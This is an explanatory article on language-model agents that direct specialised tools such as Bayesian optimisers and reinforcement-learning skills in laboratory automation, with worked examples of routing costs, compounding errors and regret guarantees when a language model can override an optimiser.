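# Language-model agents that direct specialised tools such as Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, and how these systems fail

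## How a language model uses other algorithms as tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can do a wide range of work this way, from explaining a contract to writing software, but it is poorly suited to some jobs. Choosing the next experiment in a series of twenty expensive ones requires keeping careful track of uncertainty, and moving a robot's arm requires many small corrections every second. Engineers have older, narrower methods for both. Since about 2022, they have increasingly combined these methods with language models, so that the language model plans a task and hands parts of it to them. In this role the language model is the *orchestrator*. Each method it calls is a *specialised tool*, which may be an optimiser, a mathematical solver, a trained controller for a robot or another model.

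In a chemistry campaign from July 2026, described in *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent (a language model that can call tools and act over many steps) to RoboChem-Flex, a robot that runs light-driven reactions in a stream of liquid. The chemist supplied files listing the available chemicals and their limits, and asked for a higher yield, meaning the share of the starting material that becomes the wanted product. From the files, the agent defined a search range with seven settings: the choice of catalyst, the choice of oxidant, the amount of each, the amount of a third reagent, the time the mixture stays in the reactor and the brightness of the light. The files allowed any brightness from 0 to 100%, but the robot's hardware description allowed only five levels, so the agent used those five.

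The agent then picked six varied initial experiments and left the choice of the others to a Bayesian optimiser, a program that looks for good settings in few trials. At first the chemist wanted a high yield and low reagent use. After 20 experiments the chemist asked for yield alone, and the agent moved all 20 results into a new search for that. The best yield rose from 30.0% in the first six experiments to 58.8% by the end of the campaign, which took 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign that also used Bayesian optimisation on the same robot did better, with a yield of 63.9% for the same spending on materials as the agent's, and 70.9% after 50 experiments. The agent's whole campaign cost 13% less, including about $110 for the language model.

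The agent had written a script that passed every proposal from the optimiser to the robot and every valid result back to the optimiser. The script alerted the agent when something needed interpretation, so the agent did not assess each proposal itself. In a second campaign, on how a droplet sits on a surface, the operator had time for one more experiment, and the agent chose the mixture instead of leaving the choice to the optimiser. It used as much ethanol as the equipment allowed. The droplet's contact angle was 67.8°, compared with 68.1° for the best earlier mixture and a target of 65°. The gain is too small to be strong evidence of the agent's judgement, but the example shows that either the agent or the optimiser can make the final choice.

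### The tool call

A language model only produces text, so a second program, often called the harness, runs tools such as a robot or an optimiser for it. Before the task starts, the harness puts a list of tools into the model's input. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language of what it does, and the inputs it takes with their types, such as a whole number, a piece of text or one item from a fixed list. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each input in a set format. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then either makes another call or gives a final reply. This loop of reasoning, call and result can repeat hundreds of times, and engineers call the record of it a *trace*.

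*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes about the smallest working example of such a system, in which a language model, Claude Opus 5, directed a robot that mixes dyes. The model had two tools. The first, `run_python`, ran code the model supplied. The second, `propose_setting`, took the volumes of four liquids, which had to add up to 250 microlitres. The robot mixed them, and the model received a measurement of how strongly the mixture absorbed light at three wavelengths. The model could run code any number of times before proposing each mixture. A campaign of 48 mixtures took place in one conversation, so every earlier result stayed in the model's input.

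A full optimiser needs a longer list of commands. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) presents lenz, an optimiser written for language models to operate. Its main commands fall into five groups.

| Purpose | Commands | What comes back | Uses up an experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the search | `create` | A summary of settings, limits and goals | No |
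| Ask for a proposal | `suggest` | One or more candidate settings, with scores | No |
| Commit and record | `submit`, `observe` | Confirmation that the log has the trial | Yes, the real experiment runs between the two |
| Question the optimiser | `predict`, `score`, `diagnostics` | Predictions, their uncertainty, and how well the statistical model fits | No |
| Change the search | `set-bounds`, `set-acqf`, `set-objectives`, `set-constraints` | The updated summary | No |

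Only one command in the table uses laboratory time. An orchestrator can therefore request ten proposals, compare them with its own and discard them all before using any laboratory time. Every reply has a field that shows whether the command worked. If the orchestrator requests limits outside the original search range, the reply marks the command as failed and gives the reason. This is a *loud failure*, meaning one with an explicit error message, and the orchestrator can correct the request and try again.

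The orchestrator can write a program to make the calls, as in the yield campaign, instead of making each one itself. Möller and colleagues compared designs of both kinds on a standard test function with six inputs, running each design three times with 60 evaluations per run. When the language model made each call in turn, the best score averaged 0.319, on a scale where the optimum is 1. The average was 0.557 when the main agent wrote a script to make the calls, and 0.770 when a second language model with specialist instructions wrote it. On a table of real reaction yields, the turn-by-turn design and the specialist's script both passed 90% in every run, but the turn-by-turn design needed 45 evaluations on average and the script needed 25. Three runs per design is not many, and the designs differ in more than one respect. An advantage for scripts is still plausible, because copying each candidate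 and result through the model's text is laborious and fills up its input. However, nobody judges the individual proposals while a script runs.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for problems where each trial is slow or expensive, often taking hours, and nobody has a formula for the outcome. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives the usual conditions as at most about 20 adjustable settings, no more than a few hundred trials, and an outcome that changes continuously with the settings. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and engineers used it to design physical systems long before machine-learning researchers began using it to tune neural networks in the 2010s.

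The method has two parts. One is the *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at settings nobody has tried and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Most surrogates are Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar outcomes, and it expresses the similarity of two settings as a correlation, close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. Take the simplest case, with one exact measurement *y*. Before that measurement, the model expected an outcome of *m* everywhere, with a standard deviation of *s*. For a new setting whose correlation with the measured one is *r*, the prediction becomes:

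mean = *m* + *r*(*y* − *m*)

standard deviation = *s*√(1 − *r*²)

Near the measurement, *r* is nearly 1, so the prediction is nearly *y* and the uncertainty almost disappears. Far from it, *r* is nearly 0, so the prediction is close to *m* and the uncertainty is close to *s*. With many measurements, the calculation needs matrices but follows the same principle.

The other part is the *acquisition function*, a rule that scores each untried setting by how useful it would be to test next. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists the upper confidence bound among the popular rules. This rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted mean. If the multiple is two and the surrogate predicts 0.5 for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.3, that candidate scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. A second candidate, with a prediction of 0.6 and a standard deviation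 of 0.1, scores 0.8. The optimiser tests the first candidate, even though its predicted outcome is lower, because its greater uncertainty leaves more room for a very good result. The score is used only to rank candidates, so it can exceed 1 even when the outcome is a yield, which cannot. With any multiple below one half, the optimiser would test the second candidate instead.

Expected improvement, which Frazier calls the most commonly used rule, is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a trial that fails to beat it as zero. If the best result so far is 0.55, the first candidate has an expected improvement of about 0.096 and the second about 0.070. Both rules pick the first candidate here, but they can disagree in other cases.

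The optimiser starts with a few trials spread over the search range and fits the surrogate to the results. It then tests the setting with the highest acquisition score, refits the surrogate to include the new result, and repeats until the budget runs out. Researchers measure success by *regret*, the gap between the best result found and the best possible one.

Before the first trial, somebody has to decide which settings to vary and within what limits, what counts as a good outcome, and which acquisition function to use. The optimiser searches whatever range it is given. In standard practice these choices stay fixed for the whole campaign or change only by preset rules, whereas a person tuning a process by hand changes approach as the evidence comes in. Brunzema and colleagues see this as a gap for a language model to fill. A language model can also draw on knowledge in manuals, code and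 old laboratory notes, which is hard to express as a correlation between settings.

### Reinforcement learning

Bayesian optimisation, in its basic form, treats each trial as a separate query. This works for a recipe that a robot can mix and measure in one go, but less well for a material that needs mixing, heating and curing in the right order, where each step changes what the next one can achieve. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for such chains of decisions. At each step the process is in some *state*, such as the temperature and thickness of the mixture. The learner takes an *action*, such as heating for another minute, and receives a *reward*, a number that reflects how well the process is going. A *policy* is a function that maps the learner's observations to its actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the whole chain.

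The reward often comes only at the end, when somebody tests the finished material. Most methods therefore give earlier steps part of the credit for later rewards, discounted for delay, so a step that brings no immediate reward can still be worth taking. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 three steps later counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, recommend Bayesian optimisation when each experiment can stand alone and trials are scarce. They recommend reinforcement learning or planning when an experiment is a protocol with intermediate measurements, retries and delayed effects. Getting enough data for reinforcement learning is difficult because trial and error on real equipment is rarely affordable, so laboratories use simulators and records of past runs.

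An orchestrator can use reinforcement learning in two ways. The one that takes less computation is to call a policy that has already been trained. This is usually a *skill*, a policy for one limited purpose, such as picking up a cup, that the orchestrator switches on and off. Theorists have studied such skills as *options*. Google's 2022 SayCan robot worked this way. The orchestrator calls a skill like any other tool, by sending its name and perhaps an object, and gets back a short report. The language model never receives the motor commands, so it relies on the report or a separate check, such as a camera image, to determine what happened.

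The second way is to launch a training run. The orchestrator writes the reward, picks a simulator and the training settings, starts a job that can take hours, and reads the learning curve to judge whether the new policy is fit for use. This takes far more time and computation than calling a finished policy. It also makes the orchestrator responsible for defining success, which it does through the reward. If the reward for a pouring robot counts only speed, training will favour a policy that pours fast and spills.

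### Three arrangements

The three main ways to combine a language model with a specialised method are to have the model replace the method, serve as one component of it, or direct it.

In the dye-mixing campaign, the language model almost entirely replaced the optimiser. The prompt called the inputs *x* and the outputs *y*, so the model could not use knowledge of colour. It began with equal parts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone, and after that fitted various curves to the results in Python. It matched its three target mixtures after 10, 23 and 11 attempts. A conventional Bayesian optimiser on the same robot needed 21 and 34 attempts for the first two targets and failed to match the third in 48. Qin and colleagues ran only one campaign per target and method, so luck may explain part of the gap. The optimiser also had to test 12 random mixtures before its surrogate model began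 choosing them, and the language model matched two of the three targets in fewer than 12 attempts.

Earlier evidence was less favourable to replacing specialised optimisers with language models. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPRO, a 2024 method in which a language model reads past solutions with their scores and writes new ones, got worse beyond about 20 variables. On route planning, simple rules of thumb beat every language model tested. Those tests used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old, so the figure of 20 is a poor guide to current models. A more lasting objection is that a language model proposing settings directly from past results has no explicit surrogate model, and so no calculated measure of uncertainty about untested settings. The dye-mixing model partly made up for this by writing its own statistical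 models. Peran and colleagues treat writing reusable algorithms as a separate category, "tool-creating" optimisation, in which the language model writes a program once and the program then runs without it.

In the second arrangement, the specialised method keeps its usual loop and the language model does one job within it. Brunzema and colleagues review many such hybrids. In some, the language model designs the rule that sets the correlation between settings. In others, it picks the acquisition function at each round or proposes candidates for the optimiser to filter. These hybrids keep the surrogate and its measure of uncertainty, but their designers fix the language model's role before the first trial. A model that can only pick acquisition functions cannot widen a search range that leaves out the best settings, even when there are clear signs of the problem.

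In the yield campaign, the language model directs the tool from above. It frames the problem, chooses and configures the tool, reads the results and can change the set-up midway. In some systems, such as Brunzema and colleagues' agent Sara, it can also adopt, refine or override each proposal, and must decide how much to compute before the next real experiment (a metalevel decision in decision theory). The same arrangement is common with mathematical solvers. For example, a dispatcher describes a delivery problem in prose, the language model turns the description into equations, and the solver finds the best answer to them, often with a proof that no better one exists. The proof does not show that the equations describe the dispatcher's problem correctly, and Peran and colleagues call ensuring this the central challenge of the approach.

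How useful a language model is for directing other algorithms depends on how much of the problem still has to be defined. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) suggests that language models may have an advantage where the choices are complex categories such as catalysts, where the literature is thin, or where people state changing requirements in ordinary language. Conventional Bayesian methods may remain preferable where the settings are already well defined and reliable uncertainty estimates are the main concern. On this view, a laboratory with seven well-understood settings and one fixed goal has limited use for a language model to direct its experiments, but more if the goal changes partway through. The paper also argues that language models should be compared with established optimisers, because beating random search proves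 little.

### Origins

The question of which method to use for which problem is much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice formulated it as the algorithm selection problem, which is to find a rule that maps measured features of a problem to the algorithm likely to perform best on it. In 2022 researchers at the company AI21 Labs proposed MRKL, in which a router sends each request either to a language model or to a specialised module such as a calculator or a database. HuggingGPT, from 2023, used ChatGPT to split a request into subtasks, choose a model for each from the public Hugging Face library, and combine the results into one reply. Möller and colleagues describe Coscientist, from the same year, as a GPT-4 agent that searched the web, read documentation, ran code and operated equipment to plan and carry out chemical experiments.

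Rice's rule selects an algorithm based on how well each one performs on problems of a given kind. The later HuggingGPT based its choice largely on written descriptions of the models. This makes it easy to add a new tool, since a paragraph of text is enough, but the quality of the choice then depends on the quality of the description.

### Three kinds of failure

*Routing* means deciding which tool or model receives a task, based on each one's ability and cost. *Mis-routing* means sending the task to a tool that is less suitable or more expensive than another available one. The task may still succeed, just as a person who takes a taxi to a shop two doors away still gets the shopping done, so a count of completed tasks can miss this failure.

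*Compounding error* is the fall in overall success when later steps build on earlier mistakes. If an orchestrator sets the wrong search range in its first call, every later experiment takes place inside that range, so the final result can be wrong even if every later step is carried out correctly.

The third kind produces no error message and has two forms. In a *silent failure*, the tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, as when a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high. In *silent misuse*, the tool works properly, but somebody gives it the wrong problem or uses its output wrongly. For example, a cook who sets a Fahrenheit oven to 180 for a recipe in Celsius will undercook the food, even though the oven works. When a tool's reply has the right format and reports success, an orchestrator can detect either fault only by checking the number against something outside the reply.

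## What theory says about delegation, cost and accumulated error

### Skills as options

An orchestrator that calls a skill gives up control and gets it back when the skill stops. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the standard mathematics of this arrangement more than twenty years before engineers connected language models to robots. They began from the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. To this they added *options*, courses of action that can last for many steps. An option has three parts:

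- an initiation set, which lists the states where the option may start
- a policy, which picks an action at each step while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy moves the hand to the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action, such as moving one square to the left, counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can mix skills and single actions.

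To plan with options, the planner needs to predict what each one will earn and where it will end. The value of starting an option is the average of

*r* + *γ*ᵏ*V*(*s*′)

where *r* is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, *k* is the number of steps it takes, *s*′ is the state in which it stops, *V*(*s*′) is the value of carrying on from there, and *γ* is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, a five-step skill that earns nothing on the way and ends in a state worth 10 has a value of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. The planner can ignore the individual motor commands.

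Delegation shortens the planner's horizon, which is the number of decisions between the start and the goal. Suppose a robot needs 60 motor commands to fetch a cup, with four choices for each. There are about 10³⁶ possible sequences. If the planner instead chooses among five skills and the job takes six calls, there are 15,625 possible sequences.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a grid of four connected rooms. The planner started with only the value of the goal square and improved its estimates for the other squares in repeated sweeps. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards by one square per sweep. With options that led from anywhere in a room to one of its exits, the planner had a complete and optimal plan after two sweeps. These options suited the test because the goal was itself an exit. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the exit options could not solve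 the task without single moves. An orchestrator that can only choose among ready-made skills has the same limitation. Adding more skills does not always help, because too many options can slow planning.

If the predictions about each option are correct, the plan is guaranteed to achieve the value the planner calculated. A language model usually has a short written description of each skill instead of such predictions. If a grasping skill sometimes drops the cup and its description omits this, the guarantee no longer applies.

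The planner can also interrupt an option before it finishes. At each step it can compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping and choosing again, and Sutton and colleagues show that switching whenever the alternative is worth more can improve on the original plan. To do this, the planner needs information while the option is running. An orchestrator that receives only a short report at the end cannot interrupt a robot carrying a cup towards a table that somebody has just moved.

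### Choosing between computing and experimenting

A robot's skill changes the world as it runs, but many calls to an optimiser change only the orchestrator's information. The orchestrator therefore has to decide when to stop computing and run an experiment. Brunzema and colleagues describe this as a *metalevel decision process*, in which computations count as actions. The state consists of the results so far, the optimiser's current set-up, outside information such as the user's instructions, and the record of the orchestrator's own reasoning and tool calls.

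The process has three classes of action. Computing actions, which include getting a prediction or a proposal from the optimiser and changing its set-up, do not require an experiment. An evaluation action runs a real experiment at one setting, which uses part of the budget and adds a result to the data. The stop action ends the campaign and returns the best result found. Each round consists of zero or more computing actions followed by one evaluation or a stop.

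Two methods are special cases of this process. It is plain Bayesian optimisation if the set-up never changes and the orchestrator requests one proposal per round and always accepts it. It is an unaided language model proposing its own experiments if the orchestrator never consults an optimiser and goes straight to the evaluation. The campaigns in the previous section fall between these two cases, because the yield agent could intervene when its script alerted it, and the dye-mixing model did its own calculations before choosing a mixture.

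Computing actions still take time and money. In an appendix, Brunzema and colleagues add these costs and give the orchestrator the goal of maximising the average of

value of the final result − *a* × cost of experiments − *b* × cost of computing

The weights *a* and *b* put the costs on the same scale as the result. If everything is measured in dollars and both weights are 1, a $0.50 query before a $100 experiment is worth making when it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a wasted experiment. A query that could not change the orchestrator's next choice has no value, however accurate the answer. The formula is a possible training target for future systems. Brunzema and colleagues do not claim that anyone knows the right weights, or that their agent, Sara, follows the best policy.

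### Paying for a better tool

By the same reasoning, an orchestrator choosing between tools should pick the one with the highest expected net value. If a completed task is worth *v*, and a tool succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, that value is *pv* − *c*.

Suppose a task is worth 10. A cheap tool succeeds 70% of the time and costs 1, so its net value is 7 − 1 = 6. A strong tool succeeds 90% of the time and costs 4, so its net value is 9 − 4 = 5. The cheap tool is the better choice even though it fails three times as often. The strong tool becomes the better choice when the task is worth more than 15, because the extra 20 percentage points of success are then worth more than the extra cost of 3.

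The orchestrator can often do better by trying the cheap tool first, checking the result, and calling the strong tool only if the result fails the check. We assume for now that the check is free, that it never rejects a good result, and that the strong tool is as likely to succeed on tasks the cheap one failed as on any others.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
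| Cheap tool only | 70% | 1 | 6 |
| Strong tool only | 90% | 4 | 5 |
| Cheap tool first, with a check that finds every failure | 97% | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| Cheap tool first, with a check that misses half the failures | 83.5% | 1.6 | 6.75 |

Escalation adds value only when the cheap tool fails and the check detects the failure. The cheap tool fails 30% of the time and the strong tool's net value is 5, so escalation adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 with a perfect check and 0.75 with a check that misses half the failures. A perfect check is therefore not worth using if it costs more than 1.5.

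False alarms quickly reduce the gain from escalation, because each one replaces a good result worth 10 with a call to the strong tool worth a net 5. If the check misses half the failures and rejects more than about 21% of good results, escalation is worse than using the cheap tool alone.

The tools may also fail on the same tasks. If the cheap tool fails on every task that the strong tool fails on, the strong tool succeeds on only two thirds of the tasks it receives after the cheap tool fails, though its overall success rate is still 90%. The net value with a perfect check then falls from 7.5 to 6.8.

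The example also treats a wrong result as worth nothing, when in practice it may do harm. A loss from an undetected failure affects the choice as much as an equal increase in the task's value. If the check misses half the failures, going straight to the strong tool is better once the task's value plus the possible loss exceeds about 37. A cheap tool that can fail silently may therefore be a good choice for a rough draft but a poor one for an expensive experiment.

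*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems that make such choices among language models. Some choose a model before any model has answered. Others try a cheaper model first and move to a stronger one if the answer seems inadequate, which is called "cascading". A system that chooses in advance can use only the request and information about each model, such as its price and speciality. A cascade can also use the first answer, along with the model's confidence in it or a separate checker's assessment of it.

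One system in the survey, IRT-Router, comes close to the cost rule. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, predicts the chance of a correct answer, and combines this with the price. Another, RouteLMT, chooses between a small and a large translation model based on the large model's expected improvement. Expected improvement is more useful than difficulty alone, because paying for a stronger tool is pointless if it would fail too.

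### Errors over many steps

The cost rule treats a task as a single call, but most delegated work takes many calls. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and any failed step ruins the task, the chance of finishing correctly is *pⁿ*. For a twenty-step task, that chance is about 36% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and about 82% if each succeeds 99% of the time.

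Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task a model can manage at a chosen success rate *s*:

number of steps = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 95% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 14 steps half the time, and one with 99% accuracy can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At high accuracy, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate, as in going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy, doubles the length of task the model can handle, even though the gain may look small on a test of single steps.

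Checking can have the same effect as a better model. If an orchestrator catches and repairs 80% of mistakes before the next step, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 1%, and the chance of success over twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%. The 80% has to cover both detection and repair. If the orchestrator detects 90% of mistakes and its repairs work 80% of the time, it fixes only 72% of them, and the chance of success is about 75%.

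The cost rule also limits how much to spend on the checks. If the whole task is worth 10, raising success from 36% to 82% is worth about 4.6, or 0.23 for each of twenty checks.

### Whether steps fail independently

Real steps rarely fail independently, and this can greatly change the chance of completing a task. Suppose the model gets each step right 99% of the time in nine tasks out of ten, but only 59% of the time in the tenth. The average over all steps is still 95%, but the chance of completing a twenty-step task is about 74%, twice the 36% expected if steps failed independently. The chance is higher because the mistakes are concentrated in tasks that would have failed anyway, so more of the other tasks have none.

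Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that language models completed chains of subtasks more often than their success on single subtasks predicted. They gave 19 models up to twenty linked subtasks in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, so it would complete 35% of twenty-subtask chains if failures were independent. It completed 72.7%. For all the models together, the prediction was 41% and the result was 74% on nine of the eleven services. The other two were excluded because no model could pass many of their chains.

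Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the final answer and the earlier steps that mattered for later ones, so a run could pass despite a mistake in the middle. Successful runs typically used 14 calls in total, which suggests fewer than twenty separate chances to fail. The other explanation is that a model that copes with the early part of a service tends to cope with the rest. Failures were clustered, and of the 169 runs in which the model left the service in the correct state but gave a faulty final answer, 167 were in two of the nine services. Wan and colleagues do not measure how much each explanation contributes, so the result is good evidence against the simple formula but does not measure correlation.

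Other results fall below the formula's prediction, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes departures in both directions. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If each long task is treated as four short ones, the formula predicts that the model would complete 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues infer that a model that has made a mistake tends to persist in it.

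The evidence for this explanation is weak. If one unrepaired mistake is enough to ruin a task, further mistakes make no difference. The factor of four is also an assumption, and the long tasks may have been harder. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest, which looks more like a difference in difficulty than the effect of accumulated mistakes. The pattern also doesn't hold for DeepSeek V3, which completed about 85% of long tasks, while the same calculation predicts 74%.

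Sinha and colleagues have better evidence that mistakes can cause further mistakes, because they kept every turn equally difficult. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, stayed correct through turn 15 in fewer than half its runs. The more wrong answers the researchers then put into the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record contained no mistakes, so its length matters too.

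Models that reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after their own mistakes. Most current agents use such models, so the effect may be smaller for them. But a reasoning model can still use a wrong number from a tool if nothing in its input shows the error.

Correcting mistakes can stop the chance of success from falling steadily as a task gets longer. Suppose that each step has a 5% chance of spoiling correct work, and that once the work is wrong, each later step has a 20% chance of putting it right. The chance that the work is correct settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%, and is about the same after twenty steps as after two thousand. *LEAD* (2026) presents a method with a related aim for long puzzles, in which a language model looks a few steps ahead to check its work and correct errors. An orchestrator can only recover from reversible mistakes, such as a wrong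 figure in a file, and not from those that can't be undone, such as a robot pouring the wrong reagent.

Checks are also less useful when their errors are correlated. If two checks each miss 20% of mistakes independently, together they miss 4%, which would raise success over twenty steps from 82% with one check to 96% with both. If both miss the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives limits on how far redundant checks can suppress errors, taking into account the correlation between the checks' errors. When a language model reviews its own work twice, the two reviews are more likely to miss the same mistakes than one review and a comparison with a measurement.

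### Guarantees when a language model can override the optimiser

Bayesian optimisation has mathematical guarantees about regret, which might no longer hold if a language model can override the optimiser. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) proves that these guarantees can be preserved however bad the language model's suggestions are. In this system, the language model and the optimiser can each propose a setting, and one of three rules determines what happens next.

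- The Transient rule leaves the choice to chance. The language model's proposal is likely to win at first, and the optimiser's probability of winning rises towards 1.
- The Justify rule uses the optimiser's acquisition function to score the language model's proposal. If the score is too far below the best available score, the optimiser's own proposal replaces it.
- The Constrained rule draws several possible outcomes for the language model's proposal from the surrogate. If any of them beat the highest outcome that the surrogate predicts anywhere, the optimiser adds them to temporary copies of the surrogate and uses these to choose the next setting. If none do, it ignores the proposal.

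The Justify rule can be illustrated with the two candidates from the previous section, which scored 1.1 and 0.8 on the upper confidence bound. Suppose the language model proposes the lower-scoring one, which falls short by 0.3, and the permitted shortfall is 1 divided by the trial number. In the third trial the permitted shortfall is 0.33, so the proposal passes. In the fourth it is 0.25, so the optimiser's candidate replaces the proposal.

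The guarantee bounds *cumulative regret*, the sum of the gaps between each trial's true outcome and the best possible one. Under all three rules, this total grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average gap shrinks towards zero. The best setting tested is at least as good as the average, so its gap shrinks too. After *T* trials, the total is at most of order *γ*√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *γ* is the most information that *T* trials could give about the unknown function, not the discount factor. For common surrogates, *γ* grows slowly enough that the total still grows more slowly than *T*.

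The proof has several conditions:

- The unknown function must be as smooth as the surrogate assumes, with a known limit on its complexity.
- Extreme measurement errors must be rare, roughly as they are for a bell curve.
- The multiple in the upper confidence bound must follow a formula that contains these limits.
- The language model must not have access to the result of a trial before proposing it.
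- Under the Transient rule, the expected number of trials that the language model chooses may grow only in proportion to √*T*. Under the Justify rule, the same limit applies to the sum of the permitted shortfalls. The Constrained rule instead requires a fixed upper limit on the number of outcomes drawn in each round.

Even then, the guarantee has an overall probability of failure, which the user sets in advance. Chang and colleagues call it a "no-harm" guarantee, but it concerns the rate of growth over a long campaign, so a short campaign may still do worse than plain Bayesian optimisation. On their main schedule for the Transient rule, the language model chooses an average of 2.5 trials in a campaign of 20, and about 6 in a campaign of 100. If all its choices are useless, a laboratory running 20 experiments loses an eighth of them on average.

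In their simulations, Chang and colleagues used a different formula for the multiple than in the proof, so the results do not test the guarantee directly. They still suggest the rules are robust. When random settings replaced the language model's suggestions on test functions with six to eight variables, the Transient and Constrained rules kept reducing regret and generally did better than random search, while the Justify rule was more conservative.

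The protection also limits how much a good language model can contribute. The Transient rule hands control to the optimiser on schedule even if the language model is still making better proposals, and the Justify rule can reject a good idea because the surrogate gives it a low score. Chang and colleagues designed the rules expecting a language model's advantage to fade as data accumulate. Their main simulations used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, and the dye-mixing campaigns suggest that the advantage may last longer with current models.

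The guarantee is also limited to individual proposals within a fixed search range and for a fixed goal, and the agent that Brunzema and colleagues describe can change both. If an orchestrator narrows the range to exclude the best setting and everything close to it, every later trial falls short of the best result by at least some fixed amount, so cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. A guarantee for such a system would also need limits on how the orchestrator may redefine the problem.

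### Rates that only measurement can supply

All these calculations take success rates as given, and small uncertainties in them have large effects. If a tool completes 95 of 100 steps correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Over twenty independent steps, the chance that all of them succeed would then be between 10% and 67%, which is too wide a range to determine whether the system is fit for use.

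Ordinary records of past work also usually show only how the chosen tool performed. If an orchestrator sent all the hard tasks to the strong tool, a simple comparison of success rates will make that tool look worse than it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe a statistical correction for this selection effect in routing among language models. It is harder to find out whether two tools fail on the same tasks, and the direct way is to run both on the same set.

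Detection rates are the hardest to get from records, because an unnoticed failure looks the same as a success. To measure how many failures a check misses, researchers need tasks with known answers or must introduce the faults themselves.

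## Experiments with language models and Bayesian optimisation

Several teams have tested whether a language model and an optimiser work better together than separately. They give each method the same problem and number of trials, then compare the results. These comparisons can show which method does best on a given set of problems, and removing one part at a time can show what that part contributed. They show little about mistakes in defining a problem, because the researchers usually supply the settings, limits and goal. Most of these studies also use simulated trials, in which a formula or a stored set of results supplies each outcome, so that it is practical to repeat a campaign ten or twenty times.

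### Sara and lenz step by step

Sara, the agent that Brunzema and colleagues built, consists of an ordinary language model, written instructions on how to run a campaign, and a reference sheet for the optimiser lenz. It has one tool for reading files and another for running commands. In the main experiments the model was Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the job.

At the start of a campaign, Sara uses the `create` command to translate a description of the problem into settings, limits and a goal. If Sara can infer a sensible value for every setting from the description, it tests that recipe first. If it can infer only a promising region, it gets candidates in that region from lenz. If it can infer neither, it starts with about five trials spread over the whole range.

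Once there are enough results to fit a surrogate, Sara can examine it before choosing the next trial. The `diagnostics` command leaves out each past result in turn, predicts it from the others and reports how close the predictions are. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average, Sara should not trust the surrogate yet. Sara can also ask for a prediction at any setting, or score its own idea against the optimiser's candidates.

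Sara calls `suggest` to get a proposal, which normally searches the whole permitted range. Sara can narrow the search for a single call, either to a chosen region or to the neighbourhood of the best result so far. Reconfiguring the search has a lasting effect but loses no data, because lenz logs the raw results and rebuilds the surrogate from them at every query.

Finally, Sara commits to a setting with `submit`, runs the experiment and records the outcome with `observe`. If Sara tries to record an outcome for a setting it never submitted, lenz returns an error, so the mistake is easy to notice. Sara's instructions also require it to state what each result changed before it chooses another setting.

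On a simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which attaches a nitrogen compound to a carbon ring, Sara at first mainly requested candidates from regions it chose. Later, it mainly requested candidates near the best result. It checked the diagnostics mostly in the middle of the campaign and rarely made lasting changes. Without a description of the reaction, it relied on unrestricted proposals for much longer.

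### Sara against other methods

Brunzema and colleagues compared Sara with three main alternatives. Ax is a Bayesian optimisation program, run with its default settings. In LLAMBO, a method from 2024, a language model reads a table of past trials and proposes the next one without a surrogate. In Centaur, a language model replaces some of a conventional optimiser's proposals. All the methods with a language model used Opus 4.8 and received the same descriptions. Each method ran ten times on each problem, with different random starts.

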